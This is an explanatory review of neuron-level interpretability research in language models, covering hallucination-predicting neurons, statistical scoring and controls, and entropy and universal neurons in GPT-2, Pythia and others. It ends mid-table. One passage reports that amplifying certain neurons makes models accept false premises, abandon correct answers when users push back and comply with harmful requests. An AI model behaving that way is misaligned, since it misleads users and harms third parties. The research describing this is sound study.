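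They averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. Each response therefore gave two lists of numbers. Only the lists from the answer tokens of hallucinated responses got the label 1, and everything else got 0. This should exclude neurons that are active in any answer, or throughout the response. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the labels for correct and wrong answers, which contradicts its text and is presumably a mistake.)

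The classifier estimates the probability of a hallucination as $\sigma(\sum_i \theta_i c_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training minimises the classifier's error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$, which makes most of the weights $\theta_i$ exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive weights. The researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the language model's score on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. The procedure therefore favours neurons that can be suppressed without hurting the model's ability to answer trivia questions.

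In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons made up 0.002 per cent of the total, or about 9 neurons. Mistral 7B had the largest share of the six models, at 0.035 per cent.

### Predictions on other questions

Gao and colleagues then tested the classifiers on single answers to new questions, in sets with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and NonExist asks about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy of a classifier built on equally many random neurons in brackets:

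| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three sets of real questions, H-neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in all six models. Detection is still far from reliable, since an accuracy of 70 per cent means misclassifying three answers in ten. Results on NonExist were more erratic. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance, and random neurons in Mistral 7B already reached 81 per cent.

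The neurons already predicted hallucinations before instruction tuning. The researchers applied the same classifiers to six base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was well above chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and it exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

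The researchers also ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. The H-neurons in Mistral Small had an average rank of 0.97, so they were among the neurons that tuning changed least. For the Gemma and Llama models, the researchers reported only that the averages were above 0.58, compared with the 0.5 expected for random neurons.

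### Scaling the H-neurons

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They then measured how often the model accepted a false premise in a question, relied on made-up facts in a passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. They call all four behaviours over-compliance.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. These slopes are probably in percentage points per unit of the factor, which would mean that raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. One exception was Gemma 3 4B, where amplification first made the model more likely to give in to a doubtful user and then less likely.

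The paper doesn't describe the same test on random neurons, which is a serious gap. Tripling the activations of any set of active neurons could weaken a model's resistance to bad prompts. Suppressing the neurons tended to have the opposite effect, which makes general damage a less likely explanation, but a comparison with random neurons would be much better evidence. It's also debatable whether relying on a passage with made-up facts is a fault, since people often want a model to answer from the document they provide.

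### Do the same neurons turn up again?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They trained a separate classifier on each set of questions. The classifiers for Gemma each used between 4 and 9 of the model's 348,160 neurons and had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Small sets of neurons can therefore predict hallucinations, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary.

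They measured this by repeating the selection on random resamples of the training data and comparing the chosen sets with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 10 neurons with 6 in common have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. The average index ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the questions. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out.

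The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have identical contributions. Putting a weight of 2 on one of them gives the same predictions and the same penalty as putting a weight of 1 on each. If their contributions differ slightly because of noise, the noise can determine which neuron the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty, which applies to squared weights, is lower when the weight is split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2 and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the L1 neurons were among them. A model's "H-neurons" are therefore better understood as a sample from a larger group of correlated neurons.

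Cavus and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant change. They take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role, but if the neurons caused hallucinations, removing them should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including those whose activity predicts a correct answer, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0 per cent.

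In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on more varied tasks: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on other kinds. Some individual comparisons used as few as 26 examples, as with moral judgement in Llama 3.1 8B, but the gap was at least 0.16 in every model.

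Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but the format of the answers could explain some of the pattern. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7, and both of those tests are multiple-choice. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgement, far below chance. Both tasks have two possible answers. If a model's mistakes are mostly "yes" on one task and mostly "no" on the other, a classifier that learned to detect "yes" on the first would score below chance on the second. Many of the mistakes in the study, such as mislabelling the sentiment of a financial news item, are also not hallucinations in the usual sense.

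Setting the H-neurons to zero in three of the models changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that these neurons, though useful for predicting false answers, are nearly useless for preventing them, at least in groups this small. It doesn't contradict the results on compliance, which concern a different behaviour.

### Scoring one neuron at a time

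The L1 classifier selects neurons as a set, but many studies more simply score each neuron separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a neuron has activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on the prompts in group A and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ on those in group B. The simplest score is the difference of means, $\bar a - \bar b$. It favours neurons with large activations. A neuron that averages 100 in one group and 99 in the other scores higher than one that averages 0.5 and 0, even if the gap of 1 is within the first neuron's normal variation.

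Two common scores correct for this by dividing by the spread. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations in the two groups, Cohen's $d$ and Welch's $t$ are

$$d = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n + s_b^2/m}},$$

where $s_{\text{pooled}}$ combines the two standard deviations. $d$ measures how large the difference is, while $t$ measures how strong the evidence for it is, so $t$ grows with the number of prompts. With $n$ prompts in each group, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$. A weak difference of $d = 0.2$ gives a $t$ of 2.2 with 240 prompts per group and 6.9 with 2,400. A high $t$ from a large dataset may therefore belong to a neuron whose activations overlap almost completely between the groups.

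The AUROC can also score a single neuron, with its activation as the score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_j]\Big).$$

A neuron's AUROC is the fraction of prompt pairs, one from each group, in which the prompt from group A has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. A neuron with an AUROC near 0 separates the groups as well as one with an AUROC near 1, but its activations are higher for group B. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, one extreme value can't dominate it, but it also doesn't measure how large the difference between the groups is.

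Some made-up neurons show how much these scores can disagree:

| Neuron | Group A | Group B | Difference of means | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on one prompt | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Faint but consistent | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Uses both poles | 6, 6, −6, −6 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Small shift in each pair | 1.1, 5.2, 9.2, 13.3 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

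The difference of means gives the highest rank to the neuron that fires on one prompt, while $d$ and the AUROC give it to the faint neuron, which may be too weak to affect the output. All three miss the neuron with both positive and negative activations, although their magnitudes are six times as large in group A. Scoring absolute values would find it, but would miss a neuron that is at +6 throughout group A and −6 throughout group B. Computing several scores and looking at the distributions is therefore more sensible than relying on a single ranking.

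### Sentences, non-words and false beliefs

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used Welch's $t$ to look for units specialised in language. They borrowed the method from brain imaging, where researchers find language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They gave ten models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, then selected the units with the highest $t$. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons.

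Setting the top 1 per cent of units to zero left the models unable to write coherently. Llama 3.1 8B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and still did so after the researchers removed the same number of random units. Without the selected units, it produced "of An O of An O of". Removing just 0.125 per cent noticeably lowered scores on grammar tests. The selected units clearly matter, but sentences differ from non-words in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so the contrast can't show which of these the units are for.

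The same approach worked less well for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs or maps, and found specialised units in only some models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the selected units did no more harm than removing random ones. Removing units selected by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic affected performance on the theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

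### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The natural score uses the difference within each pair, $\delta_i = a_i - b_i$:

$$t_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta/\sqrt{n}}.$$

In the last row of the table above, the activations vary widely between pairs, which hides the small difference between the groups. The differences within pairs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the paired $t$ is 4.9, compared with 0.05 for Welch's $t$.

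Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each. They compared absolute activations on the two groups of sentences with Welch's test, so their score ignores the pairing. Most of their analysis again concerns the residual stream. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* scores every neuron in the Qwen3 model using pairs, and reports that the neurons that best distinguish correct grammar are concentrated in early layers, while those for conceptual distinctions come later.

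Minimal pairs are limited because they test only the change the researcher has made. A neuron that distinguishes "sleep" from "sleeps" may respond to subject-verb agreement, or just to the letter "s". A balanced set of sentences, with the ending right in half and wrong in the other half, can separate these two explanations. It's also hard to make minimal pairs for properties such as hallucination that depend on what the model has learned.

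### How many neurons separate the groups by luck

Suppose someone runs 8 prompts of one kind and 8 of another through Llama 3.1 8B and looks for neurons whose activations separate them perfectly. If a neuron is unrelated to the distinction and has no tied activations, every way of dividing the 16 ranked activations between the groups is equally likely. There are

$$\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870$$

such divisions. Two of them are perfect, one with group A on top and one with group B on top, so the probability of perfect separation is 2/12,870. Across 458,752 neurons, the expected number of lucky ones is 458,752 × 2/12,870, or about 71. Larger groups quickly reduce this number:

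| Prompts in each group | Possible divisions | Neurons expected to separate perfectly by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 3,641 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 71 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 5 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 0.3 |

The expected number doesn't depend on whether the neurons are independent. But many neurons are correlated, so those that separate the groups by chance tend to do so together, and the actual number can be far from 71 in any one experiment. Keeping the top 1 per cent hides the problem, because it always returns 1 per cent of the neurons, even if none is related to the distinction.

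The standard remedy is a correction for multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected neurons to a chosen level $q$. It selects the $k$ neurons with the smallest p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest of the $N$ p-values is at most $qk/N$. With 8 prompts in each group, a test based on ranks can't give a p-value below 2/12,870. At $q = 0.05$, the method would therefore select either no neurons or at least 1,426 of them. Eight prompts per group are too few for this test unless the distinction affects a very large number of neurons.

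### Marker neurons

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an automated search for "marker" neurons and SAE features. The system rescales the activations, groups similar prompts, and compares each group with the rest using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is equivalent to testing whether the AUROC differs from 0.5. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons, then discards candidates with a small Cohen's $d$ or a small ratio between the two sets' average activations. A language model proposes descriptions of the remaining candidates and tests them on new prompts, including both prompts that should activate the candidate and prompts that shouldn't.

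They tested the system on MLP neurons in a weight-sparse transformer, a model trained with most of its weights at zero to make it easier to understand. It found marker neurons for several kinds of Python syntax, including some that other researchers had already identified by hand. The neurons' mean accuracy in the validation step was over 75 per cent, which is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on balanced prompts but still leaves many errors. Neurons in ordinary models are probably harder to describe.

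In the experiments on SAE features for different languages, a language model then judged whether each candidate that had passed the statistical test matched its category, and kept only 0.2 to 4.0 per cent of them. Researchers have also applied contrastive selection to harmful and harmless requests, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a feature found this way that appears to contribute to refusals.

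### Controls

Testing the neurons on new prompts is the easiest way to guard against chance separations. Each of the 71 neurons expected to separate 8 prompts from 8 by chance has a 1 in 12,870 probability of separating another 8 from 8 in the same direction, so the expected number that pass both tests by chance is about 0.006. The new prompts should come from a different source or template, because prompts from the same template would share any accidental difference between the groups.

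Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole selection. Any neurons that pass do so by chance, and because the activations are unchanged, their number reflects the correlations between neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues combined this check with a split of their data. Depending on the phenomenon, 63 to 95 per cent of the units selected on one half were also selected on the other. When they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03 per cent, close to the 1 per cent expected from random selection.

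Testing on new prompts and shuffling the labels can't rule out a neuron that responds to some other consistent difference between the groups. If the prompts in group A are all longer, a neuron that tracks position in the text will also separate the groups on new prompts, and will stop separating them when the labels are shuffled, just as a neuron that tracks the intended difference would. The prompts in the two groups therefore need to match in length, format and, where possible, vocabulary. For hallucinations, this means comparing correct and wrong answers of the same length, ideally to the same questions.

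Tests that change activations need a comparison with other neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, for example, found that removing the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. But random neurons can make the comparison too easy, because zeroing a neuron with an activation of 0.01 hardly changes the residual stream, while zeroing one with an activation of 3 may change it a lot. A fairer comparison uses neurons from the same layers with similar typical activations and output vectors of similar length.

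Some neurons fire strongly on almost any text. They are likely to score well on the difference of means, and removing them may damage everything the model does. One can filter them out by measuring activations on a large sample of unrelated text and discarding neurons that exceed some threshold on nearly every prompt. In gated models, the threshold should apply to the absolute activation, since activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron that is always active may still carry information in how strongly it fires, so it is safer to examine these neurons separately than to assume they are irrelevant.

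## Neurons that choose a word and neurons that set confidence in GPT-2

The searches for French neurons and hallucination neurons started with two groups of prompts. Another approach is to start with the output and look for neurons that change it. Researchers have found two kinds this way in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Some neurons raise or lower the logits of particular words. Others change how confident the model is but leave its ranking of possible next words almost unchanged. They act through the final normalisation, which quick calculations of a neuron's effect usually leave out.

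### The "an" neuron

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that produces one token at a time has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the next word. Researchers looked for the neurons responsible for this choice in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each. Their prompt mentions picking a pear from a pear tree, then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gives " an" (the space is part of the token) a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", " a" is more likely than " an".

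They then ran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time patching in one layer's activations from the apple prompt. If $\Delta$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the share of the gap that a patch recovers is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}.$$

For example, if $\Delta$ is 2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt, a patch that brings it to 0 recovers half of the gap. The two MLP layers that stood out were layer 0, which GPT-2 needs for almost everything, and layer 31. Neurons in the same MLP layer don't feed into each other, so the researchers could patch those in layer 31 one at a time. Patching neuron 892 recovered 50 per cent of the gap. Patching the whole layer recovered 49 per cent, so the other 5,119 neurons had almost no net effect.

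The patch probably worked by raising the logit of " an", rather than by lowering that of " a" or activating a later neuron. The neuron's output vector has a far higher dot product with the vector for " an" than with the vectors for almost all other tokens, and the few exceptions are close variants such as " An". The neuron therefore contributes directly to the logit of " an", and no other neuron in the model matches that token as well.

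To test whether this held beyond one pair of prompts, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy, probably because other neurons also promote " an". The word occurred 12,000 times in the text but was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times, so the neuron's activation matches GPT-2's predictions much better than it matches correct English. This larger test shows only a correlation. The causal evidence comes from the apple and lemon prompts, and it doesn't explain how the model determines that "apple" is coming.

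Most words probably don't have a neuron like this. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a good match for " though", but its activation predicted that token poorly because the neuron also promotes " however". The researchers then searched for pairs of a neuron and a token that match each other much better than either matches anything else. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation predicted the token well. Because the search picks out the cleanest cases, it is weak evidence of how common such neurons are.

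### Neurons that promote and suppress groups of words

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by every unembedding vector gives one number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the distribution of these numbers to sort neurons automatically. If a neuron strongly affects a small group of tokens and barely affects the rest, the distribution has heavy tails and therefore high kurtosis. Among these neurons, those with positive skew (a longer tail on the positive side) are prediction neurons, which raise the group's logits, and those with negative skew are suppression neurons, which lower them. A third type, partition neurons, changes the logits of most of the vocabulary. For example, one partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of all other tokens.

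In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters had much the same pattern.

Suppression neurons are easy to misread. For example, one neuron lowers the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, yet neurons like it fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines several prediction and suppression neurons for the same group of tokens, each with its own errors, to get a better-calibrated estimate. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

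### How a neuron can change confidence without choosing a word

GPT-2's training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron's large weights should serve some purpose. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model. It also had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron, so it barely favoured any token over another. Because it was in the last layer, it couldn't act through later layers either, and the purpose of its large weights was unclear.

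The answer lies in the final normalisation. Leaving out its learned parameters, GPT-2 computes its logits as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $W_U$ contains the unembedding vectors and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Anything that increases the variance of $x$ makes the denominator larger and shrinks every logit, even if $W_U$ ignores it.

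Suppose the coordinates of the stream have a standard deviation of 3, and that the dot products for three tokens are 9, 6 and 3 before the division. The logits are then 3, 2 and 1. Now a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and to all three unembedding vectors, with a standard deviation of 4. The dot products stay the same, but the standard deviation of the stream rises to $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$:

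| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the neuron | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Probability without the neuron | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.83 |
| Logit with the neuron | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | |
| Probability with the neuron | 54% | 30% | 16% | 0.99 |

The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident. The neuron increases the loss by 0.21 if A is the correct token and reduces it by 0.59 if C is correct. This is the same as raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. Gurnee and colleagues called neuron 945 an entropy neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher and higher values, the denominator grew greatly and the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that lowered the entropy and whose output vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction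 (a cosine similarity of −0.886).

Fixing a neuron's activation at an artificial value shows what the neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

### Freezing the normalisation

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism by separating the two routes. They replaced a neuron's activation $h_i$ with its average $\bar h_i$, which changes the final residual stream to

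$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar h_i - h_i)\,w_i .$$

The average absolute change in the loss is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the denominator frozen at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only through its own dot products. They call the change in loss that remains the direct effect. (Elsewhere, "direct" usually means bypassing later neurons, but the last layer has none.) The score

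$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

is roughly the share of the effect that goes through the normalisation. In the example with three tokens, removing the neuron with the denominator frozen at 5 leaves the logits at 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, so the direct effect is zero and the score is 1.

On 25,600 tokens of web text in GPT-2 Small, freezing the denominator removed a substantial part of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. It made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. This test gives much better evidence than the earlier intervention because it uses the neurons' ordinary activations.

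Stolfo and colleagues also found that entropy neurons write almost entirely to directions that GPT-2 Small's unembedding almost ignores. The unembedding turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits, so it has room to use every direction. But a singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions by how strongly a matrix amplifies them, showed that it almost ignores the last dozen or so. Dropout, a training method that randomly sets values to zero, may encourage this. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout ignored about ten directions much more completely than an otherwise identical version trained without it.

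Entropy neurons also appeared in LLaMA-2 7B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Pythia. The normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the neurons' effect therefore comes through some other mechanism, and "entropy neuron" describes them less completely.

### When the model hedges

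Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, resetting it to the average whenever it went higher. This slightly lowered the loss where the model had been right and raised it where the model had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity kept the loss from rising further.

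Neuron 2378 is especially active on repeated text. GPT-2 has attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This makes the model very confident, sometimes wrongly. If "Mr. Smith" appears in a text and "Mr." appears again later, the next name may well be different. When the researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and clipped the neuron during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. On repeated phrases in natural text, it fell by at most 20 per cent. Switching off the strongest induction head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, so induction heads raise the model's confidence but also help to activate a neuron that lowers it.

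Token-frequency neurons also affect confidence, but they do so by changing the logits directly. When a model has little to go on, a sensible fallback is to predict each token according to how common it is. These neurons change the logits along a direction whose entry for each token is its log frequency minus the average log frequency over the vocabulary. To identify them, the researchers ablated each neuron, restored the logits along this direction, and measured how much of the ablation's effect on the loss disappeared.

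In Pythia 410M, increasing the activation of neuron 417 in the last layer moves the predictions closer to the token frequencies, although its output vector makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This appears to happen because the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. On repeated text, clipping this neuron made the model less confident, so its effect also depends on the context.

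### Entropy neurons in later work

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this even more directly by replacing the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a linear operation. The three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium then stopped having any effect, and the models became overconfident. The models' average gap between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). The neurons also became less effective in a comparison model that received the extra training but kept its normalisation, so the training explains some of the change.

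Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also changes the model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons are responsible. It took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors and kept the ten whose effect on the logits varied least. Base and post-trained models shared most of these ten neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a neuron with unchanged output weights could still fire more or less often after post-training. The selection rule also returns ten neurons for any model, even one with fewer than ten entropy neurons.

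*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It reports that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models, and that ablating them significantly changes what the models generate. This fits the finding that neuron 2378 restrains GPT-2 when it copies repeated text. But shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token is most likely. If ablation changes a model's most likely answer, these neurons must also change some logits relative to others.

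### The statistical profile of a neuron

Both kinds of neuron came to light through simple statistics. Some of these describe a neuron's pre-activation, which is its value before the nonlinearity. The mean and variance aren't enough, as these two made-up neurons show:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 10 on 1 token in 100, otherwise 0 | Bell curve |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
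| Share of values above zero | 1% | 54% |
| Skew | 9.8 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 98 | 3 |

Neuron 1 looks like a detector for something rare. Neuron 2 is active to some degree about half the time and is less likely to have a simple description, though the shape of its activation distribution alone isn't enough to tell.

Other statistics can be computed from the weights alone. In a model trained with weight decay, the size of a neuron's input and output vectors suggests how much the model relies on it. The variance, skew and kurtosis of the output vector's dot products with the unembedding vectors distinguish entropy, prediction and suppression neurons. The cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output vectors indicates whether it strengthens or removes what it detects. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all neurons that are active most of the time have input and output vectors pointing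 in almost opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and it isn't clear what they are for.

Weights can also reveal neurons that act on attention. Attention heads often attend almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. In the typical GPT-2 Medium head, the vector copied from this marker is about 19 times shorter than the vectors from other tokens, so attending to it effectively switches the head off. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 switches off a head in the next layer this way. Its dot products with the unembedding would not reveal this effect.

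### How many neurons recur across training runs

If training happened to go slightly differently, would the same neurons appear? Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. For every neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy with the most similar activations over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will be fairly good by luck, so they subtracted the best correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other copy's layers:

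$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here $m$ runs over the four other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

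In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons counted as universal, just over 1 per cent. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia 160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, fire rarely, and have high skew and kurtosis. Many are easy to describe. Some respond to a single word, to the previous token, or to the position in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a neuron that fires on the letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

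The researchers take the low share as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. It is fairly weak evidence. A neuron can have a clear function in one copy while another copy splits the same function between two neurons, and neither would then match it well. The cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried several cut-offs at three points in the training of GPT-2 Small:

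| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share of universal neurons almost five times as large, while training from 100,000 to 300,000 steps changes it much less. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

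Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero badly disrupts the model's predictions, while setting all the other neurons to zero changes little. The second result is hard to believe, because those other neurons make up about 94 per cent of the MLP neurons. Much of the damage from removing universal neurons came from the first layer, which GPT-2 can't do without anyway.

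### Information in the negative range

A list of a neuron's strongest activations covers only one end of its range, and Wasserstein neurons show how much that can leave out. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measures their Wasserstein distance from a bell curve, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match it. The neurons with the largest distances, called Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different values to similar inputs. Larger models have more of them, as *Input differentiation via negative computation* (Kong, Ning and Shavit) had reported earlier.

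Neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B, for example, separates "for" from "the". In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most strongly, its values before the nonlinearity were negative for both tokens. The values still differ after the nonlinearity because GELU is not flat below zero. It turns −0.7 into about −0.17 and −4 into almost exactly 0. A list of top activations for such a neuron would contain neither token.

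To find out whether models use this range, Kong and colleagues set negative pre-activations to zero in the 1 per cent of neurons per layer with the largest distances, and left positive ones alone. In gated models, they did this to the gate's input. As a control, they did the same to enough neurons with small distances to cause an equal rise in perplexity, which took 40 per cent of all neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the models on minimal pairs, measuring how often each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP covers a broad range of grammar, while TSE concentrates on agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. The scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50:

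| Model | Test | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
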